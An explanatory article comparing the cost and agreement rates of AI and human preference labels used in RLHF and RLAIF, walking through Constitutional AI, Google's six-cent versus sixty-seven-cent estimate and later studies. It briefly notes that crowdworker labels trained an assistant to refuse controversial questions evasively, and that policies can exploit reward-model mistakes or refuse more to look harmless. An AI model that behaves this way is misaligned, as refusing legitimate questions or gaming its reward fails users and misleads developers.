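# How much cheaper AI preference labels are than human ones

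## What preference labels are, and how Anthropic replaced some of the human ones in 2022

A preference label is a record of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. At first, people made all the labels. Language models can now make them too, and part of the appeal is price. Google researchers estimated in 2023 that a label from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person. Judging such an estimate requires knowing what a label does in training and how to tell a good labeler from a bad one.

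### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The label consists of the prompt, the two answers and which one the person preferred, but not the reason. The person may have known that Zuma had left office, or may just have liked the politer answer.

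A label also doesn't mean that the preferred answer is correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, points out that labelers only have to prefer it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some developers ask labelers how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of up to eight points, but often reduce the reply to a win or loss before training.

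In the standard recipe the labels first train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by swapping the part that predicts the next word for a part that produces the score. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old piece of statistics for paired comparisons:

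P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ squeezes any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, averaged over all the labeled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's lead grows. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

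The reward model then stands in for the human labelers. The policy, which is the model that developers actually want to improve, writes responses to a large set of prompts; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human taste, a policy that chases the score without restraint can end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximizes

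average score − τ × (distance between the policy and the starting model)

with τ setting how strict the leash is. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the labels directly, but they need the same kind of label.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the labels. It is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the labels come from an AI labeler, a language model prompted to choose between the two responses. The steps after labeling can stay the same, so cheaper labels reduce the cost of labeling but not the cost of the rest of training.

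### How to read an agreement rate

Researchers usually check an AI labeler by measuring its agreement rate with people, which is the share of pairs on which both pick the same response. Random guessing gives 50 percent. People don't always agree with each other, so 100 percent is the wrong upper benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one labeler to the next. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers, offered to him for comparison, that are very close in content. Two careful people can easily disagree about which answer is better in a pair like that.

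Suppose, for example, that every pair has a more popular response, and that each person independently picks it 85 percent of the time. Two people then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² of the pairs, or about 75 percent. An AI labeler that also agrees with people 75 percent of the time is doing as well as a second person would, even though it seems to get a quarter of the pairs wrong. An AI labeler that always picked the popular response would agree with any one person 85 percent of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. It would do this without any insight that people lack, just by choosing more consistently. But if people agreed with each other on 95 percent of some other set of pairs, 75 percent would be a poor result for an AI labeler.

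The agreement rate also hides what kind of mistakes a labeler makes. Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels have high noise and low bias, AI labels low noise and high bias. A reward model trained on enough pairs can average out scattered errors. If the AI labeler goes wrong in the same direction every time, say by favoring longer answers, the reward model learns that preference along with everything else, and two labelers with identical agreement rates can produce rather different policies. (People have consistent biases too. Lambert lists a weakness for flattery and for wordiness among them.)

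### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI*, a paper that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. When they had used human labels earlier, crowdworkers tended to reward evasive responses to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, sometimes staying evasive for the rest of the conversation.

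Anthropic's researchers started with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with nearly anything. In the first stage, they gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the same model to criticize its answer and rewrite it in light of the criticism. In the rewrite, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated this cycle four times per prompt, each time using a randomly chosen one of 16 written instructions about what to look for. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

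Preference labels first appear in the second stage, where the newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt and an AI labeler (the paper's "feedback model") chose between them. The labeler's prompt contained the conversation, one principle drawn from a second set of 16, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". Under one principle, the labeler chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Under another, it avoids choosing responses that are too preachy. Drawing a different principle for each pair made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

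A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers took the labeler's probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the result as a soft label. If the labeler puts 80 percent on A, the training target is 0.8. The loss then weights the two possible outcomes 0.8 and 0.2, and is smallest when A's score is about 1.4 points higher than B's. With a hard label of 1, which records only the labeler's pick, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers the labeler gave a probability of 80 percent were right roughly 80 percent of the time.

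In a variant, the labeler wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering. This usually committed it to one option, which pushed its probabilities to nearly 0 or 100 percent. The team therefore limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, so that no label corresponded to a score gap of more than about 0.4 points. Without that limit, the trained assistants tended to give more extreme responses.

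The reward model learned from both kinds of label at once (the paper calls it a preference model):

| What the labels compare | Who made them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | 135,296 |
| Harmlessness | AI labeler | 182,831 |

AI labels therefore made up about 57 percent of the total. None of them concerned helpfulness, so the phrase "without human labels" is accurate only for harmlessness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts (a model generated the other 140,335), and the assistant that did the rewriting in the first stage and the step-by-step labeling in the second had been trained with human helpfulness labels.

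Bai and colleagues tested whether language models of 2022 could identify the better of two responses, using 438 pairs. They took 221 pairs from earlier work, on which models by then scored well over 90 percent, and wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful answer should rank above an evasive one. They compared the language models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved the larger language models' accuracy, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. That brought them close to the reward models, and the trend suggested that language models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would be competitive.

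This is decent evidence that the approach was worth trying, though the answer key came from Anthropic's own researchers. They don't report how often two people agree on these pairs, so the scores can't be compared with human agreement. A side test on 254 conversations avoided this problem by leaving out the hard cases and keeping only conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both placed at the same extreme of the harmfulness scale.

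Crowdworkers tested the trained assistants more directly, chatting with pairs of models and choosing the better response at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions. They judged the assistants trained with AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels, and not much less helpful. Those trained with AI labels were also almost never evasive.

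However, this result is an imperfect comparison of human and AI labels. Anthropic had collected the human harmlessness labels by asking workers to choose the more harmless response, which favored refusals. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the question and explained itself, so the human-labeled assistant was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on. That assistant also began reinforcement learning from a raw pretrained model, while the AI-labeled one had the benefit of the rewriting stage. AI labels were clearly good enough to train a well-liked assistant, but it is hard to say how much of its lead came from the labels themselves.

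Anthropic has kept the general approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values Anthropic intends for its models, says that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's announcement of the document adds that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the rewriting step, in which Claude rewrote responses to fit the relevant section of the constitution before the researchers trained it on them. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behavior in their tests rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

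RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. In their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues used AI feedback so that people could concentrate instead on a small amount of careful oversight, in this case a page or two of principles that anyone can read. They also wanted to change objectives faster. A team that changes what it wants from a model has to collect new human labels, and Lambert describes a typical contract for these as running about six weeks, with the first batches going largely to calibration. With an AI labeler, the team rewrites a principle and runs the labeling again. Bai and colleagues reworded their principles in this way when too much training made their assistant preachy. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a dollar figure for a crowdworker's comparison or for the computing behind the 182,831 AI comparisons.

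## Google's 2023 estimate: six cents against sixty-seven

Google researchers estimated that a preference label costs about 6 cents from a language model and 67 cents from a person, using rates from September 2023. The estimate appears in an appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compared training on human labels with training on AI labels for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. It is for the summarization task, where a labeler reads a post and two short summaries and picks the better one.

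### The calculation

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. The average prompt, with its instructions, post and two summaries, came to 830 tokens, and the model's written reasoning added 61. Each pair went through the model twice:

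AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.057

Input accounts for 87 percent of the cost of an AI label, so that cost depends mostly on how much text the model has to read.

For the human label, Lee and colleagues used Google Cloud's charge for having people classify text, which ran from $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words:

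Human label = (304 / 50) × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

The cost ratio is therefore about 11.7. The paper gives it as "over 10x", and Lee and colleagues rounded it to "10x cheaper" in their 2024 conference slides.

### Why each pair goes through twice

Half of the AI cost comes from a precaution against order bias, a language model's tendency to favor a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this bias by showing their labelers each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest labeler picked the same position both times on 18 percent of pairs, so its preferred summary changed with the order. In 94 percent of those cases, it picked the first summary. The smallest labeler picked the same position on 56 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices, and that position was nearly always the second.

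The remedy is to average the two runs. If the labeler gives summary A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 40 percent when A comes second, the soft label is 65 percent. If the order decides everything, the two runs cancel out and the label lands near 50 percent, which trains the reward model to score the summaries about equally. This keeps the bias out of the labels, but such a label doesn't show which summary is better.

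The order of the responses still affects newer models' verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose between summaries, and swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 percent of their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found less order bias in frontier and reasoning models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing the first response almost exactly half the time. But that measure only detects an overall preference for one position, so a judge that switches towards the first response as often as towards the second would get a perfect score despite contradicting itself. The reversals seem to happen mostly on close pairs, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found for models judging which of two texts students would find easier.

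### How far the ratio moves

PaLM 2, Google's own family of models, made the labels in the study, but the cost estimate used GPT-4's price as a stand-in. Google Cloud's *legacy pricing* lists one PaLM 2 model, Text Bison, at $0.00025 per 1,000 characters of input and $0.0005 per 1,000 of output. At roughly four characters per token, a label would cost a fifth of a cent, and a human label would cost more than 300 times as much. Text Bison may be less capable than the version that did the labeling, though, so this calculation is better taken as a reason for caution about using GPT-4's price than as a corrected estimate.

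The calculation also seems to leave out half of the model calls. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the labeler first writes out its reasoning. It then receives the whole prompt again with that reasoning attached, and the researchers read its probabilities for "1" and "2". They do this for both orders of each pair, which makes four calls, but the appendix includes the cost of only two. Adding the other two at GPT-4's rates raises the cost of the AI label to about 11 cents and lowers the ratio to about 6. Having the model name its choice at the end of its reasoning would be cheaper, but it would give a hard label instead of a soft one.

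The two ends of the human price range are volume tiers. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI pricing* lists $129 per 1,000 units for the first 50,000 units in a month and $90 per 1,000 for the next 950,000. The higher price covers only about 8,200 pairs of summaries. A team that ordered labels for all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset within one month would pay about 57 cents per label, almost exactly 10 times the price of an AI label.

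These are also list prices for sorting text into categories, because Google Cloud listed no price for comparing two texts. Its price for labeling sentiment was more than 50 percent higher, which would make human labels about 18 times as expensive as AI labels.

The number of raters has a larger effect on the cost, because Google Cloud charged for each one separately. Lee and colleagues assumed one rater per pair, which is realistic for this dataset. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who built it at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), usually collected a single label per pair. Where they had three, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Using three raters at Google Cloud's prices would triple the cost.

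| Assumption | Human label | AI label | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.67 | $0.057 | 11.7 |
| Google Cloud's lower price | $0.55 | $0.057 | 9.6 |
| Google Cloud's higher price | $0.78 | $0.057 | 13.7 |
| Three raters per pair | $2.00 | $0.057 | 35 |
| One order only for the AI labeler | $0.67 | $0.029 | 23 |
| All four model calls priced | $0.67 | $0.11 | 6 |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up an AI labeler. Including the first two would raise the ratio, while including setup would lower it, especially for a small project with few labels to spread the cost over. "About ten" is fair for short texts, one ordinary rater and GPT-4's 2023 prices, but a team with different needs could easily get a figure several times higher or somewhat lower.

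The 182,831 AI labels in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000 at 6 cents each and about $122,000 at 67 cents. Both prices are for comparing summaries of Reddit posts and depend on the length of the text. Anthropic's labeler compared replies in conversations, so the real amounts could have been quite different.

### How often the labels matched human ones

Cheaper labels save money only if they are good enough to train on. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2's largest version agreed with the human label on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, 69.1 percent of helpfulness pairs and 72.1 percent of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues chose these prompts from about ten per task using the same pairs, so agreement would probably be slightly lower on new pairs. With the plainest prompt, agreement was 76.1, 67.8 and 69.4 percent.

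Lee and colleagues compared the AI labeler's 78 percent agreement rate with human figures from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with hired labelers 77 percent of the time. The comparison probably favors the AI labeler, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence, and confident choices tend to be easier to agree with. The human figures had no such filter. When Stiennon and colleagues set cut-offs for high confidence, they placed them where they expected labelers to agree with researchers 80 percent of the time. By that standard, 78 percent is close to human performance but probably not above it.

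For the two dialogue tasks, the human labels came from Anthropic, and people agreed with each other less. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The AI labeler's 69.1 percent on helpfulness is higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 63 percent is an average across crowdworkers that the paper doesn't tie to helpfulness in particular, and it measures their agreement with researchers, while the 69.1 percent measures the AI labeler's agreement with crowdworkers.

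Smaller labelers cost less to run but did worse. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0 percent for the largest PaLM 2 model to 73.8 percent for a smaller one and 62.7 percent for the smallest, which also had the severe order bias.

### What the labels did in training

Lee and colleagues then used each kind of label to train the smallest PaLM 2 model as a policy. Human evaluators ranked the responses on the summarization and helpfulness tasks, and on the harmlessness task they rated each response separately as harmless or harmful. In a small follow-up on 70 examples, annotators ranked the two policies' summaries blind, and the scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly.

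| Measure | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| | AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy's result | Human | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| | AI | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Policy's result, corrected for length | Human | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| | AI | 59% | 61% | 91% |

The policy results for summaries and helpfulness are win rates over the model before reinforcement learning. The harmlessness results are the share of responses that evaluators rated harmless, which was 64 percent before training. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The policy trained on AI labels had a significant advantage on harmlessness, but a policy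 can raise its harmless rate by refusing more often.

The correction for length matters because evaluators tend to prefer longer responses, and training lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters to about 160. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating the length ratio of two responses to the chance of winning, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The correction removed more than half of the apparent gain on summaries for both AI and human labels, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

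Surprisingly, the policies did equally well even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices on all three tasks, by as much as eight points on helpfulness. Part of the explanation is that the test favors human labels. The test pairs came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels could gain accuracy by learning the raters' habits as well as what makes a good response.

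The reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. Lee and colleagues compared labels from a plain prompt with labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The plain labels produced the more accurate reward model, at 77.9 against 74.2 percent, but evaluators preferred the policy trained on the detailed labels 59 percent of the time. Agreement rates were little better as a guide. The detailed labels had scored only two points higher on agreement than the plain ones. When the smallest labeler replaced the largest, agreement fell by 15 points, but the policy's win rate fell only from 71 to 68 percent, which was not a significant difference, and both win rates were 59 percent after the correction for length. With so few policies to compare, some of this may be chance, but a team choosing a labeler would be unwise to rely on agreement alone.

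In this study, AI labels were a cheap substitute for human labels, but combining the two didn't improve results. On summaries, a policy trained on both beat the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not significant.

### Would it be better to copy the labeler?

Lee and colleagues asked whether AI labels could replace human ones. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned the need for labels from a strong model that could write the answers itself. A developer could skip the labels and train the weaker model to imitate the strong model's answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

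Sharma and colleagues tested this on several open models, using questions that people had put to ChatGPT. In the usual recipe, a model first learns to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trains on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. They used a tenth of the questions for imitation and the rest for labels. The labels often raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten points. But imitating GPT-4's answers, with no labels, did as well or better for every model they tried. When they used GPT-4 for both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Claude in GPT-4's place.

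They argued that this happens because preference labels can only reward answers that appear in the pairs. If a weak policy writes mostly poor answers, the better of two is often still poor. They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which a teacher's typical action ranked around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Training on perfectly accurate labels improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

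The criticism also concerns cost. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model has to read both answers before it can compare them. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, output cost twice as much as input, so reading a question and two answers cost about as much as reading the question and writing one answer of the same length. Comparing the pair in both orders doubled that, not counting any instructions or reasoning. An AI label could therefore cost a tenth as much as a human one and more than an answer from the same model.

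This applies to the main result in Lee and colleagues' paper. Their starting model learned from summaries written by Reddit users. Evaluators preferred the trained policies' summaries to the Reddit users' about 80 percent of the time, so the users' summaries were evidently easy to improve on. A natural comparison would have been to train the small model to imitate summaries by the large PaLM 2 model, which might have worked as well as training a policy on labels.

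Some of their other results are harder to explain this way. The smallest PaLM 2 model improved a policy of its own size, which had no larger model to learn from. On helpfulness, Lee and colleagues used the same model as both the starting policy and the source of feedback, and the trained version beat the original 66 percent of the time. That experiment used direct scores from 1 to 10 instead of preference labels, so it supports AI feedback in general more than AI labels in particular.

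Sharma and colleagues' tests also have a weakness, which is that GPT-4 wrote the answers, made the labels and judged the finished models. In the Claude version, Claude did all three. The judge may have rated a model trained to imitate its own answers more highly than people would have. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators.

Sharma and colleagues also don't extend their claim to human labels, since people asked to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, even if they can recognize a good answer. They expect AI labels to be more useful when the policy's own attempts include answers better than the teacher's. A developer training a small model can often use a larger one as the teacher, but there is no better teacher when the policy is already the strongest model available.

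## Other estimates, from near parity to more than a hundredfold

Google's 67 cents and 6 cents reflect particular choices about the number of raters, the length of the text and the model. Researchers who chose differently have arrived at cost ratios from about 1.5 to several hundred. All of these estimates fit the same general formula:

Human label = raters per item × pay per rating + overhead per item

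AI label = runs per item × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Pay per rating is the hourly wage multiplied by the time a rating takes. Overhead includes platform fees, recruitment and labels the buyer pays for but discards. AI labeling has overhead too, since someone has to write and test the prompt, but published estimates usually leave this out.

### The same labels at late-2026 prices

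In 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By late 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $8 and $40 for the company's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for Anthropic's leading public model.

The table below applies Google's figures (830 input tokens, 61 output tokens, two runs and a 67-cent human label) to other models. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output, so the last two rows add 5,000 reasoning tokens to each run.

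| Model | Output tokens per run | AI label | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 61 | $0.057 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61 | $0.0002 | about 3,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | $0.018 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | 5,061 | $0.005 | 128 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with reasoning | 5,061 | $0.42 | 1.6 |

For the same pair of summaries, a human label can cost from 1.6 to about 3,000 times as much as an AI label. Input tokens made up most of the cost with GPT-4, whereas output makes up nearly all of it with a reasoning model (97 percent in the last row). At about 8,200 output tokens per run, a label from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost as much as the human one.

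A developer probably wouldn't pay for that much reasoning about two short summaries. It makes more sense for long or difficult responses, but people also take longer to compare those, so human labels would cost more too. Lee and colleagues found a wide gap in agreement between their largest and smallest labelers, so a model that costs an eightieth as much as the best one may also be a worse labeler.

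These figures will soon be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80 percent three weeks after releasing it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A cost ratio based on the launch price would have been about five times too low within a month. OpenAI also takes 40 percent off background jobs that can wait up to eight hours, which suits labeling well.

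### What other researchers have paid

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the price of 1,000 AI preference labels at $6, 50 times cheaper than labels from crowdworkers (45 times in their introduction). At the 50-fold ratio, a human label would cost about 30 cents. Both the AI and human prices are well below Google's. Part of the AI saving came from batching several pairs into one prompt, so that the model read the instructions only once per batch.

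They also report that GPT-4 agreed with human labelers 65 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. But the 65 percent is for a single GPT-4 prompt, and the $6 price is for 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Flipping a quarter of the labels would lower a 65 percent agreement rate to about 58 percent.

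Dubois and colleagues wanted to imitate a crowd of human labelers at low cost for testing training methods. They added noise deliberately because a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent and gave misleading results about what happens when a policy exploits its reward model's mistakes. The noisy version ranked eleven methods almost exactly as human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A researcher could therefore compare methods on $60 of AI labels before spending about $3,000 on 10,000 human ones.

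Two studies from 2026 give prices for classification labels, which sort a single text into a category. These prices are only a rough guide to the price of preference labels, which involve comparing two responses.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had people and GPT-5.2 label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They say the AI labels cost "roughly one-tenth" as much as the human ones. Unlike Google's similar figure, this one compares the $28 total for 24,774 AI training labels with the $316 total for 3,800 human ones. Per label, they report $0.083 for people and $0.001 for GPT-5.2, a ratio of about 80.

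Even this comparison overstates the cost of human labels a little. The $0.083 is the human budget of $416 divided by 5,000 comments, but three or six people rated each of 1,200 of those comments. Dividing by all 8,150 ratings gives about 5 cents each, and a ratio closer to 50. The ratings were cheap because the comments were short, with a median of 14 words across the full collection. In the main round, Hakimi and colleagues paid six workers for a total of 18 hours, or about ten seconds per rating. The platform charged a fee of a third on top of their wages.

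Classifiers trained on 3,800 of GPT-5.2's cheaper labels did about as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels. With all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, they did better than the classifiers trained on human labels for three of the four models tested.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found a much wider range within one task. They paid £0.41 to have three crowdworkers label each German restaurant-review sentence, or about $0.55 at the exchange rate Hakimi and colleagues used. They estimated that labeling a sentence would cost at most $0.0025 with a model running on their own hardware and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. The crowdworkers therefore cost at least 220 times as much as the self-hosted model, but only about 1.5 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro.

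The near parity comes from using an expensive model to process a lot of text. The estimate assumes about 10,000 tokens per sentence. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, so $0.36 per sentence implies roughly 9,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A single crowdworker cost about $0.18 per sentence, half as much. Donhauser and colleagues made their AI labels with Gemma-3-27B, an open model, instead of GPT-5.2 Pro. On the harder of their two tasks, where labelers also had to mark the relevant words, models trained on Gemma's labels did better than models trained on the crowdworkers' labels with all four methods they tried. Models trained on an expert's labels did better still with three of the four.

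A cost ratio is easiest to interpret when both labels are equally good, but sometimes the cheaper one is better. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or singular. The best model was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for the human majority vote. On a task like this, paying for more human raters might still not match the model's accuracy.

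Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. A human label therefore costs over 100 times as much as an AI label, and sometimes over 1,000 times as much. His example of an AI labeler is GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't produce long reasoning, so the AI price wouldn't apply to a frontier model that reasons at length.

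| Estimate | Kind of label | Human label | AI label | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Preference | about $0.30 | $0.006 | 50 |
| Lambert | Preference | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Classification | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |
| Donhauser and colleagues, own hardware | Classification, three raters | £0.41 | at most $0.0025 | at least 220 |
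| Donhauser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro | Classification, three raters | £0.41 | $0.36 | 1.5 |

### Spending the same money on each

If AI labels cost a hundredth as much, a team can buy a hundred times as many. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave human and AI data the same dollar budget to test whether the extra labels produce a better model. Lee and colleagues had instead compared similar numbers of human and AI labels.

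They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpfulness and summarization. They priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30, about 127 times the cost of an AI-labeled pair for helpfulness ($0.0102) and 67 times the cost of one for summarization ($0.0194). They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data only. With $100, they could buy 76 human-labeled pairs or about 9,800 AI-labeled helpfulness pairs.

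Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then trained directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The model then answered 2,048 test prompts, and an AI judge compared its answers with reference answers.

Most of the gain from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, win rates levelled off or fell, and Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 88 to 79 percent at the $1,000 budget. Human data barely improved helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000, which bought only 769 pairs. At $13,000 it overtook the best result from AI data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, it never caught up. Small amounts even did harm. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 percent before training to 20 percent with 230 human-labeled pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

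Splitting a $13,000 budget didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 percent of it on human data and the rest on AI data. With these mixtures, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56 percent, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for the best AI data. Lee and colleagues had also gained nothing from combining human and AI labels. Neither result rules out a more selective mixture, in which people label only the pairs that are hard for an AI labeler.

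The human price is the least reliable number in the cost comparison. Banerjee and colleagues took it from a 2022 red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. They divided the project's labor cost of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 conversations collected. Holding a hostile conversation is a different job from choosing between two summaries, and Google's estimate for the latter was about half as much. Banerjee and colleagues checked only prices from $1.00 to $1.60, while other estimates run from 30 cents to over $10. At 30 cents per pair, the $13,000 human dataset would have cost $3,000.

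The AI data could also have cost much less. About 99 percent of its cost came from having the AI labeler, Qwen-3-32B, vote 32 times on every pair. On average, 92 percent of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have produced the same label. With one vote per pair, the cost ratio for helpfulness would have been around 2,800 instead of 127, which strengthens the case for AI data on a small budget.

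A bigger problem with using these results to judge labels is that a model also wrote the prompts and both responses in the AI datasets, so the comparison is between entire datasets. On helpfulness, $100 of AI data and $13,000 of human data contained roughly the same number of pairs, and the human data was better for at least two of the three models. That suggests the AI data's advantage there was mostly its price. On summaries, price can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen did worse with 12,000 human-labeled pairs than with a similar number of AI-generated pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars.

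The summaries, rather than the labels, may explain the difference. The human-labeled summaries come from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the AI-labeled ones. Training began by imitating the preferred summaries, so the AI data may have done better because it contained better summaries to copy. This would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating a strong model can work as well as training on its labels. A cleaner test would compare human and AI labels on the same pairs of summaries.

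The AI judge may also have contributed. Its instructions for summaries were to consider coverage and accuracy only if a summary was concise. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, and those trained on AI data averaged 92. Two members of the team checked the judge by labeling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing, so those labels are a poor standard for checking the judge.

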